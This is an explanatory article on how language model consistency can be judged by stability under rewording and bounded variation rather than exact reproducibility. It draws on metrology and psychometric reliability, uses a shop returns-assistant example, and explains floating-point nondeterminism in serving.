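# Judging language models by stability under small input changes and bounded output variation instead of exact reproducibility

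## Why the same question can get different answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and then build it into chat assistants, coding tools and customer service systems. Such a system may give two different answers to the same question, and a slight rewording may change the answer again. People expect most software to give the same output for the same input. Researchers disagree about how far that expectation suits language models, and some have proposed other ways to judge whether a model is consistent enough to rely on.

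Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. Its online assistant, built on a language model, has the returns policy in its instructions and can use software tools to look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes, "I bought these headphones 20 days ago. Can I return them?" The correct answer is yes. The assistant's reply depends on a calculation and, usually, on a random number.

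### From a prompt to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are the units into which software cuts text before the model processes it. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model takes the prompt (the customer's question together with the shop's instructions and anything else in the conversation) and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

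$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer support system with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate to a human, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. They treat each step as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. If the model gives the steps scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, then at a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of about 64% and denying the request about 2%.

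A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. It involves no deliberate randomness, so here it would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. Looking up the order occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637, and escalation occupies the next stretch, up to 0.839. With the same scores, a draw of 0.50 therefore leads to an order lookup, while a draw of 0.70 sends the customer to a human.

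Temperature controls how much the draw matters. Hydari and Iqbal's figures for the same four scores are:

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Fewer than one draw in a thousand denies the request at the lowest of these settings, compared with about one in thirteen at the highest. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one and sampling becomes greedy decoding. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers a "temperature zero" setting usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

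Most language models use temperature sampling, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. A known weakness of this method is that every token can still be drawn at any temperature above zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one of them. Many decoders therefore exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

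Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which is different from picking the most probable whole answer, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* also points out. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "You" 0.4, and the most likely way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.5 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "You". Greedy decoding starts with "Yes", so its sentence has a probability of at most 0.30, while the best sentence starting with "You" has a probability of 0.36. It is therefore a mistake to treat the greedy answer as the model's "real" answer and sampling as noise added to it.

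### One answer is one draw

After the decoder picks a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer input, repeating this until the answer is complete. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish with negligible probability, but a great many are sensible sentences.

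Each token becomes input for the ones after it, so early differences spread. A random draw at the first token can therefore determine the outcome for the customer. If the assistant's reply to the headphones question happens to open with "Unfortunately", the rest is more likely to be a refusal, because sentences with that opening tend to be refusals.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The prompt, model and settings therefore determine a distribution over possible answers, and the answer a user sees is one draw from it. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Randomness In Large Language Models* that researchers who use models to classify documents should treat the outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate random sampling,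 but numerical rounding and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

How would the shop find out what its assistant's distribution looks like? Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose the obvious method: fix the prompt and the settings, run the model $N$ times, start each run afresh with no memory of the others, and count. If response $i$ turns up $n_i$ times, its estimated probability is

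$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{n_i}{N}.$$

If the assistant approves the return in nineteen of twenty runs, its estimated probability of approval is 0.95. One approval in one run gives almost no information, since an assistant that approves the return 55% of the time will quite often do the same. Even twenty runs will miss an answer with a true probability of 1% about 82% of the time, and at a shop with thousands of customers, a 1% error happens daily. Garcia-Lorite and Merino list the possibility of missing rare outcomes among the limits of their method.

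Most people see one answer and generalize from it. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and had learned to distrust single outputs. Before she had programmatic access to a model, one researcher recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in the ChatGPT window, looking for rare behavior. Even formal evaluation procedures frequently treat models as deterministic functions, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*.

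### Four senses of "the same output"

Counting how often an answer recurs requires a rule for when two answers are the same. At least four rules are in use, and they can give very different counts for the same set of runs.

The strictest rule compares outputs character by character, so "Yes, you can return them." and "Yes, you can return them!" count as different. Much of its appeal is that applying it takes no judgment.

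A looser rule compares final answers. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measure agreement across runs both for the raw output and for the answer that a program extracts from it. The extraction takes some care, because replies that give the same decision can begin with different words. The correct reply begins with "Yes" if the customer asks "Can I return them?" and with "No" if the customer asks "Is it too late to return them?" A program that looks only at the first word will wrongly report a disagreement.

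Two outputs can also give the same final answer but differ in meaning. "Yes, as long as you send them back in the next ten days" and "Yes, whenever you like" both approve the return, but the customer who gets the second reply may turn up too late. In *The Challenge of Consistency in Generative AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Karl Werder describes repeatedly asking a system to define "stressor". It defined the term as a stimulus, event or condition, then as a demand, event or circumstance, and then as anything that causes stress. A casual reader would accept any of these, but a researcher who has to state which concept a study measures would not treat them as interchangeable.

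Checking whether two responses mean the same thing is also harder than checking whether their characters match, because a person or program has to judge the meaning. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sorted differently worded responses by hand into groups with the same meaning, and they note that rules, clustering software or another language model could do this instead. They treat the sorting as part of the measurement, which means it needs validation too. That seems right, because a lenient sorter will make any model look consistent.

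Runs can also differ in the actions a system takes. Many systems now use tools as well as write text, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines consistent behavior for them as selecting the same tools, in the same order, with the same arguments (the details passed to each tool, such as an order number). Tiny differences in text can matter a lot for these actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. In the shop, two runs might both send the customer the message "I have processed your refund" while one refunds the headphones and the other refunds the entire order.

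Two outputs that match in every character, including tool calls, also match in final answer, meaning and requested action. Looser kinds of agreement do not guarantee stricter ones, and a customer can read the same reply while the system takes different actions. Which kind matters depends on the job. For the practitioners whom Reif and colleagues interviewed, consistency meant that the meaning or the logic held steady while style and phrasing could vary.

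### Four episodes at the returns desk

Suppose the model gets the headphones question twice. One reply is "Yes, you're within our 30-day window." The other is "Yes, you still have ten days to return them." The wording and some details differ, but both replies are correct and lead the customer to do the same thing, so there is no reason to fix the difference.

Now the customer rephrases the question: "I'd like to send back some headphones. I bought them 20 days ago. Is that possible?" This time the assistant refuses. A deliberate change to the input, such as a rewording, a typing error or a new layout, is called a perturbation. This one is meaning-preserving, so the correct answer is still yes and the refusal is an error. The error is worrying because customers have no way to know which phrasing works. But a single refusal could be due to chance, and the original wording could occasionally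 produce one too. To find out whether the rewording made the difference, the shop would have to run both wordings repeatedly.

Next, a customer writes that the purchase was 40 days ago. Only a single digit has changed, but the correct answer is now no, so the assistant should change its reply. *MAWILE* (2026), a test bench for language models that grade other models' outputs, separates edits that should change a verdict from edits that should not. A test needs both kinds, because an assistant that approves every return would get a perfect score on a test made up only of edits that should not change the answer.

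Finally, suppose the assistant gets the 40-day case wrong and, besides writing "yes", calls the refund tool. The money goes to the customer's card, and the shop cannot get it back. If the assistant had only written "yes", an employee could have corrected it in the next message. The reasoning error may be the same in both cases, so a count of wrong answers would not distinguish them. Garcia-Lorite and Merino account for the difference by letting the evaluator assign a penalty to each possible response.

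### Exact reproducibility and three alternatives

The usual standard and its three alternatives can each be put in a sentence.

- Exact reproducibility: the same input under the same settings gives the identical output, character for character.
- Stability under small input changes: the answer stays the same when a perturbation leaves the correct answer the same.
- Bounded variation: differences between outputs stay within a limit that someone stated in advance.
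- Graceful failure: when the system does fail, the failure comes gradually, or the system signals it, or the harm is limited.

Exact reproducibility is a poor standard for judging the assistant at the returns desk. By that standard, the harmless difference in wording is a defect. The standard does not cover the refusal after the rewording, because a reworded question is a different input. An assistant could also meet it while paying out the same wrong refund every time.

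People who test models with altered prompts are concerned with stability. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) defines generalization this way, so that a model generalizes only if its behavior holds steady across variants of a prompt that mean the same thing. Bounded variation appears in advice to social scientists on replicating research that used language models. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) counts a replication as successful when its estimates fall within margins fixed beforehand, such as two standard deviations around the originally reported mean, even if the labels are not identical.

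Graceful failure has the most scattered origins, partly because it combines three different properties. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) is relevant to gradualness because it applies each type of perturbation at five levels of severity, so an evaluator can see whether performance declines steadily or drops suddenly. Limiting harm is closer to what risk managers do in banks and insurance companies, where Garcia-Lorite and Merino work. No single author or standards body has proposed the three criteria together.

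## Repeatability, reproducibility and test-retest reliability in measurement

A chemist who measures the sulfur in one sample twice will usually get two slightly different numbers. Metrology, the science of measurement, has had terms for this kind of variation for decades, and psychologists have their own terms for the same problem in tests of people. Language model researchers have borrowed terms from both fields. This causes some confusion because many people in computing, unlike metrologists, use "reproducible" to mean "identical".

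### Definitions from metrology

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement precision* as how closely values agree when someone measures the same or similar objects repeatedly under specified conditions. *Measurement repeatability* is precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, which means the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time.

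JCGM's entry on *measurement reproducibility* has the same form, but its conditions include different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may use different procedures. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. This advice is also useful for testing language models, because a developer's claim that a model's results are "reproducible" means little without saying whether the wording, the model version, the temperature or only the date changed.

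The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses nearly the same definitions in ISO 5725, its series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods. Part 1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), treats repeatability and reproducibility as two extremes. Results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions. Intermediate conditions include the same laboratory repeating a measurement a month later.

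Neither body requires identical results. ISO explains that a concept of precision is needed because tests on presumably identical items in presumably identical circumstances "do not, in general, yield identical results". ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1981) opened with almost the same sentence. A laboratory that follows the standard estimates and reports the spread of its results, usually as a standard deviation. The definitions set no limit on that spread, so it is a mistake to cite these standards as a reason why a language model must always give the same output. A model whose answers vary has a repeatability like any other measured system, though it may be poor.

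### Two sources of spread

ISO's statistical model separates the variation within a laboratory from the variation between laboratories. Standards Malaysia (2002), which adopted ISO's 1994 edition of Part 1 unchanged as a national standard, gives the model as

$$y = m + B + e.$$

Here $y$ is a single test result and $m$ is the general mean for the material. $B$ is the laboratory's component of bias, which stays constant while a laboratory repeats its measurement but differs between laboratories, and $e$ is a random error that is different for every measurement. If a laboratory's instrument reads a little high all day, that offset is part of $B$, while the small differences between its readings are part of $e$.

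To estimate both, the organizers of an experiment send samples of the same material to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures its sample several times. ISO's Part 2 (2025) covers this design. If $B$ and $e$ are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

The repeatability variance $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance within a laboratory, and $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories. The reproducibility variance $\sigma_R^2$ is their sum, so it can never be smaller than the repeatability variance.

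A standard deviation does not directly show whether two results are suspiciously far apart, so ISO also defines limits on the difference between them. In 95% of cases, two results obtained under repeatability conditions should differ by no more than the repeatability limit $r$. The reproducibility limit $R$ is the equivalent for two results from different laboratories. ISO's Part 6 (1994) gives the standard method for calculating both limits.

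The usual factor of about 2.8 takes two steps to derive. The difference between two independent results, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, has variance $2\sigma^2$ and therefore a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. So

$$r = 1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r \approx 2.8\,\sigma_r, \qquad R = 1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_R \approx 2.8\,\sigma_R.$$

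The 1994 text calls differences larger than these limits "suspect". They are a reason to look for a cause, such as a contaminated sample or a mistake in the procedure.

### Wordings in place of laboratories

The same arithmetic works for a language model, with prompt wordings in place of laboratories. Suppose the shop tests its returns assistant on a fixed list of questions. It writes four wordings of the list, all with the same correct answers, and runs each wording five times. The average scores for the four wordings are 70%, 74%, 78% and 82%, and the scores from repeated runs of any one wording have a standard deviation of 2 points.

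The overall average is 76%, so the four wordings deviate from it by −6, −2, 2 and 6 points. The squares of these deviations add up to 80, and dividing by 3 (the number of wordings minus one) gives a variance of 26.7. This slightly overstates the effect of wording, because each average comes from only five runs and would vary a little by chance. The run-to-run variance is $2^2 = 4$, so chance contributes $4/5 = 0.8$ to the variance of the averages. The shop subtracts that and continues:

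| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between-wording variance | 26.7 − 0.8 | 25.9 |
| Repeatability variance | 2² | 4 |
| Reproducibility variance | 25.9 + 4 | 29.9 |
| Reproducibility standard deviation | √29.9 | 5.5 points |
| Repeatability limit | 2.77 × 2 | 5.5 points |
| Reproducibility limit | 2.77 × 5.47 | 15 points |

If the shop had rerun only one wording, it would have concluded that two test scores should rarely differ by more than 5.5 points. Two employees who each write their own version of the questions should expect differences of up to about 15 points. Wording accounts for 87% of the reproducibility variance, and rerunning one wording measures none of it. A thousand more runs of that wording would only give a more precise estimate of the 2-point standard deviation between runs.

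The 15-point estimate is rough because it rests on only four wordings, which play the role of laboratories here. According to Standards Malaysia's text, the true probability attached to a limit may differ considerably from 95% when there are fewer than 30 laboratories. If the effects of wording follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the shop's reproducibility limit runs from about 10 points to more than 50. The shop would learn more from adding wordings than from adding runs.

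The source of the wordings also matters. According to the same text, organizers should ideally choose laboratories at random from all those that use the method, because volunteers may not be typical. They should also not rely only on specialized reference laboratories, whose results would show how the method performs when experts use it. Four tidy paraphrases written by the assistant's developer have much the same problem. Customers write in fragments, make typing errors and tell long stories about the headphones, so results could vary more across their messages.

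It also matters who controls the wording. The shop writes the assistant's standing instructions, so it can test several versions, choose one and keep it unchanged. Variation between versions then does not affect customers. The shop cannot fix the wording of customers' messages in the same way. How large a limit the shop should accept is a separate decision and depends on how serious an error would be.

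### Scores and single decisions

ISO restricts Part 1 to methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale. A percentage score on a long list of questions is close enough to continuous, but the score can stay the same while the answers change. If the assistant gets 76 of 100 questions right in each of two runs, the 24 mistakes in the first run may be on entirely different questions from the 24 in the second. Up to 48 customers would then get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the other.

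The limits work badly for a single yes-or-no decision, where the rate of disagreement between runs is more useful. For discrete results, the 1994 text defines the limit as the smallest value that covers the difference between two results with a probability of at least 95%. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the difference between two runs can only be 0 or 1. An assistant that approves a return in 98% of runs will give different answers in 3.9% of pairs of runs, so its repeatability limit is 0. If it approves the return in 95% of runs, its answers will differ in 9.5% of pairs, and the limit is 1.

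### Reliability in psychological testing

Psychologists use the term "reliability" where metrologists use "precision." Test-retest reliability is how closely scores agree when the same people take the same test more than once. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely scores agree between different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing, such as two sets of arithmetic problems of equal difficulty. One reason to write a second version is that people remember questions from the first.

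Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adapts both ideas to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, which amounts to sampling stability. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, which is a form of perturbation stability. Lin adds stability across settings and model versions, which has no equivalent in classical testing.

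| What changes | Metrology | Psychology | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deliberate | Repeatability | Test-retest reliability | Sampling stability |
| The wording | Reproducibility, if wordings stand in for laboratories | Parallel-forms reliability | Perturbation stability |
| Settings or model version | Reproducibility or intermediate precision | No classical equivalent | Parameter and version stability |

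The columns do not match perfectly, because psychologists usually express reliability as a correlation or a proportion, whereas ISO's measures are in the units of the original results. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the test takers:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. Reliability therefore depends on how much the true scores of the tested models vary. Suppose a benchmark has an error standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. For closely matched models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it drops to 0.5, although the benchmark is just as noisy. A correlation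 also doesn't detect a uniform shift. If every model scores exactly 5 points lower on the second test, the correlation between the two tests is still perfect.

Such a coefficient can't be calculated for a single model, because it depends on differences between test takers. In Lin's procedure, the researcher instead runs the complete questionnaire in separate sessions, perhaps 5 to 100 times depending on how variable the responses are, and examines the distribution of scores. The researcher can also set the desired precision in advance, for instance by continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is within 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes about 25 runs. Although its name comes from psychology, this procedure is closer to an ISO repeatability estimate than to a traditional reliability coefficient.

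Psychologists also check internal consistency, which is whether questionnaire items meant to measure the same trait agree with one another. Lin cites research in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Very high internal consistency can also be a warning sign, because a model may be keeping up a coherent story instead of responding to each item independently.

### Retesting a system that does not remember

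A person who retakes a test may remember the questions, have practised in the meantime, or be tired. A stateless model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so a researcher can give it the same questionnaire a hundred times in an afternoon without these effects.

In the 1994 text, test results are independent when no earlier result on the same or a similar object has influenced them. An operator who recognizes a duplicate sample may be tempted to report the same number again, so the text suggests coding the samples and measuring them in random order. Independence is easier to achieve with a stateless model than in many laboratories, because starting a new session is usually enough.

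Chat websites may have memory features or custom instructions that carry information between sessions, so Lin recommends using an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Some research software also stores responses and returns the stored copy when it receives the same request, so the responses match perfectly however consistent the model is. Lin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not reuse responses this way at the time of writing. One remedy Lin suggests is to add a unique identifier to each prompt, although, strictly speaking, this turns the retest into a test with a very small change to the input.

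A model that retains nothing from earlier sessions may still have seen a well-known questionnaire, along with typical answers, in its training data. Lin therefore advises against copying established test items word for word. If a model does systematically better on one form than on an equivalent form with different vocabulary, it may be recalling the first form from training.

The biggest difference from testing people is that a company can replace the model between tests. Of the causes of variation that remain at temperature zero, Lin considers unannounced model updates the greatest threat to reproducibility. ISO's repeatability conditions exclude this kind of change. The 1994 text says laboratories should not recalibrate their equipment between measurements unless recalibration is part of every measurement. A researcher who uses a commercial model may have no way of knowing whether it was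 updated between measurements.

The interval between tests has a different meaning for language models than for people. Psychologists may wait weeks before a retest to learn whether a trait lasts. For a model with fixed weights, a retest after an hour mostly measures sampling variation, while a retest after six months also picks up any changes the provider has made. A researcher who pools results from both intervals cannot tell which of these caused the spread.

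Variation between repeated results can come from the instrument or from the object being measured. In a laboratory, the method is the instrument and the sample is the object, so metrologists attribute the variation to the method. Similarly, when a researcher uses a language model to label documents, the model is the instrument, and averaging several runs gives a better measurement. But when the shop tests its assistant, the assistant is the object, and its run-to-run variation is a real property of it. Averaging test scores doesn't remove that variation for customers, because each customer gets the output of a single run.

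### A framework for medical questions

The most direct application of these terms to language models comes from medicine. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) take their definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommends that developers of AI-enabled medical software quantify both properties. They measure repeatability by keeping the model, prompt, settings and patient case the same, and reproducibility by changing the prompt. Their five prompts ask for different styles of diagnostic reasoning, such as working from the biology of a disease or using Bayesian inference to update the probability of each diagnosis.

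Each property has two scores. The semantic score concerns the meaning of the responses. A separate program turns every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For semantic repeatability, Shyr and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of runs, take the average $\bar{S}$ and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{S} = \frac{\bar{S} + 1}{2}$$

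The internal score concerns the probabilities from which the decoder picks each token. At each position, Shyr and colleagues take the $k$ most probable tokens and calculate the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$, when all $k$ tokens are equally likely. The internal repeatability score is

$$\tilde{H} = 1 - \frac{\bar{H}}{\log_2 k},$$

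where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over all positions and runs. A high score means that the model usually had a clear favorite for the next token.

For reproducibility, the semantic score compares the average embedding for each of the five prompts, and the internal score compares the average entropy for each.

Shyr and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small open model. All three are old by 2026 standards. The test cases were 90 unpublished cases of patients with rare diseases and 518 questions from the US medical licensing examination, rewritten to require a diagnosis instead of a choice from a list. The researchers ran every combination of case, prompt and model 100 times, which produced 912,000 responses. They set the temperature to 0.5 and limited sampling to the 30 most probable tokens.

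The Bayesian prompt gave GPT-4 higher semantic repeatability on both sets of cases. For all three models, the choice of prompt affected repeatability less on the rare diseases than on the exam questions. Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets. Shyr and colleagues suggest that the models may have been stable on rare diseases because they had not seen these cases in training and fell back on generic reasoning. If so, this stability does little to recommend the models, since a generic answer is of little use to a doctor with a difficult patient.

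The study also tested whether consistency was associated with correct diagnoses, using GPT-4 and the exam questions. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. For the fifth, which asks the model to reason from symptoms, signs and laboratory findings, internal repeatability was higher when the diagnosis was correct (p < 0.001). Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the judgments of correctness came from an earlier study in which physicians reviewed GPT-4's outputs, not from a review of the new runs. Still, it suggests that consistency does not dependably indicate whether a diagnosis is correct.

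The reproducibility scores also differ from ISO's quantity because they reflect the $B$ term in ISO's model but leave out $e$. Suppose a model answers "meningitis" in half of its runs and "migraine" in the other half, under all five prompts. The average embedding is then about the same for every prompt, so semantic reproducibility is close to perfect, although two randomly chosen responses disagree half the time. A model can therefore score higher for reproducibility than for repeatability, whereas ISO's reproducibility variance always includes the repeatability variance.

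The internal reproducibility score has a different weakness, because it can be perfect even when the model's diagnosis changes. If one prompt makes the model 90% sure of meningitis and another makes it 90% sure of migraine, the entropies can be equal. Shyr and colleagues acknowledge that the semantic scores may depend on which program produces the embeddings. The choice of prompts also matters. All five come from a study that had already validated them, so in ISO's terms they are closer to specialized reference laboratories than to a random sample of the ways doctors phrase questions.

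### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose the shop used to accept returns within 14 days, and its assistant still applies the old rule. In every run and with every wording anyone tries, it refuses the customer who bought headphones 20 days ago. Test-retest and parallel-forms agreement are therefore perfect, and the repeatability and reproducibility limits are both zero. But the assistant will score 0% every time if the shop tests it only on purchases made between 15 and 30 days ago.

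ISO keeps the two issues apart by dividing accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true value, or in practice to an accepted reference value. Precision, according to ISO, "does not relate to the true value". The 1994 text gives the example of a method for measuring sulfur that consistently fails to extract all of it. Every laboratory using the method will get a result that is too low, though the laboratories may agree closely with each other. Repeating the measurement only gives a more exact estimate of the wrong number. To discover the error, someone has to test the method on a sample of known sulfur content, just as the shop has to check its assistant's replies against the current returns policy.

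Psychologists similarly distinguish reliability from validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Lin tells researchers to establish reliability first, because an unreliable instrument cannot be valid. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 limits the correlation to about 0.71. With perfect reliability the limit is 1, but the actual correlation can still be zero.

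A model can also fail a test consistently for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT-4 read stories about people who make tactless remarks. GPT-4 failed when the researchers asked directly whether the speaker had known a relevant fact, but succeeded when they asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known it or not. Lin attributes the failure to an unwillingness to commit without high certainty. Repeating the direct question a hundred times would have measured that caution more precisely, but the researchers could still have mistaken it for an inability to understand the story.

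## Exact reproducibility: what it takes and what it shows

Identical output could be worth having even though it does not make an answer right. Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical output, although a computer that repeats a calculation should get the same result.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

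Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem with floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

A language model computes the score of every token by adding up long lists of numbers. The graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then combines the results. To save money, servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides the sums, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an article about SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. On the three-digit machine, adding all three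 numbers in one block gives 1.00, but putting 1.00 in one block and the two small numbers in another gives 1.01. The same question can therefore produce different token scores depending on how many other people are using the server.

The differences are usually far too small to change which token ranks first, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, use the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny numerical change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks "butter". Every later token depends on that choice. Such a flip is more likely in a long answer. If one token in a thousand were close enough to a tie to flip, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one flip.

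Results vary mainly because the load on the server is unpredictable, and the load determines the batch. Many engineers used to blame the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He's post rejects this as the main cause in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Running a language model usually involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first, so the same batch gives the same result every time. Results also vary with load on servers that use ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

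### Fixing the order of the sums

He tested the explanation by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

He then rewrote three of the model's basic operations, including matrix multiplication, so that they always divide and add up a sum in the same way, whatever the batch size. Engineers call a program for a single GPU operation a kernel, and they call kernels with this property batch-invariant. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. They ran more slowly, however, because dividing the work in a fixed way can leave part of the GPU idle. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard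 software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after He improved one of the kernels.

Later measurements of the slowdown from determinism vary widely. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut the batch's speed by 56% in its example. A Japanese engineer's test on one GPU took only 18% longer. The slowdown depends on the model, the hardware and the mix of requests, so none of these figures applies generally.

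*LLM-42* and *CoRun* both try to avoid that slowdown. *LLM-42* generates tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them under fixed conditions and redoes any that do not match. *CoRun* relies on the observation that most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. The server can therefore pad its batches to a standard shape.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse its calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. The shop's returns assistant could benefit from this reuse because every conversation opens with the same standing instructions. *Vosti* (2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole system. Every run must give bit-for-bit identical raw scores at each position in the output when the model, deployment configuration, prompt and state of the random sampler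 are all fixed. By this definition, the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, failed *Vosti*'s tests. The definition is strict because scores can differ in their last digits without changing any token.

The definition also includes the random sampler, so exact reproducibility does not require greedy decoding. The sampler's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed. If the server uses the same seed and the scores are identical, the model will produce the same text again, even at a high temperature.

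### What users of hosted and local models can get

Most people who use a language model do not run the server it runs on. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular route, such as its developer's own interface or a cloud company's. The models had to judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. For each requirement, a model had to choose "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to every deployment five times on each of two days.

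All fourteen deployments gave differing outputs for at least one prompt, and twelve changed at least one label over the two days. The table shows some of the first day's results, as the number of prompts out of 70 on which something differed between the five runs.

| Model and route | Label | Cited passages | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
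| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

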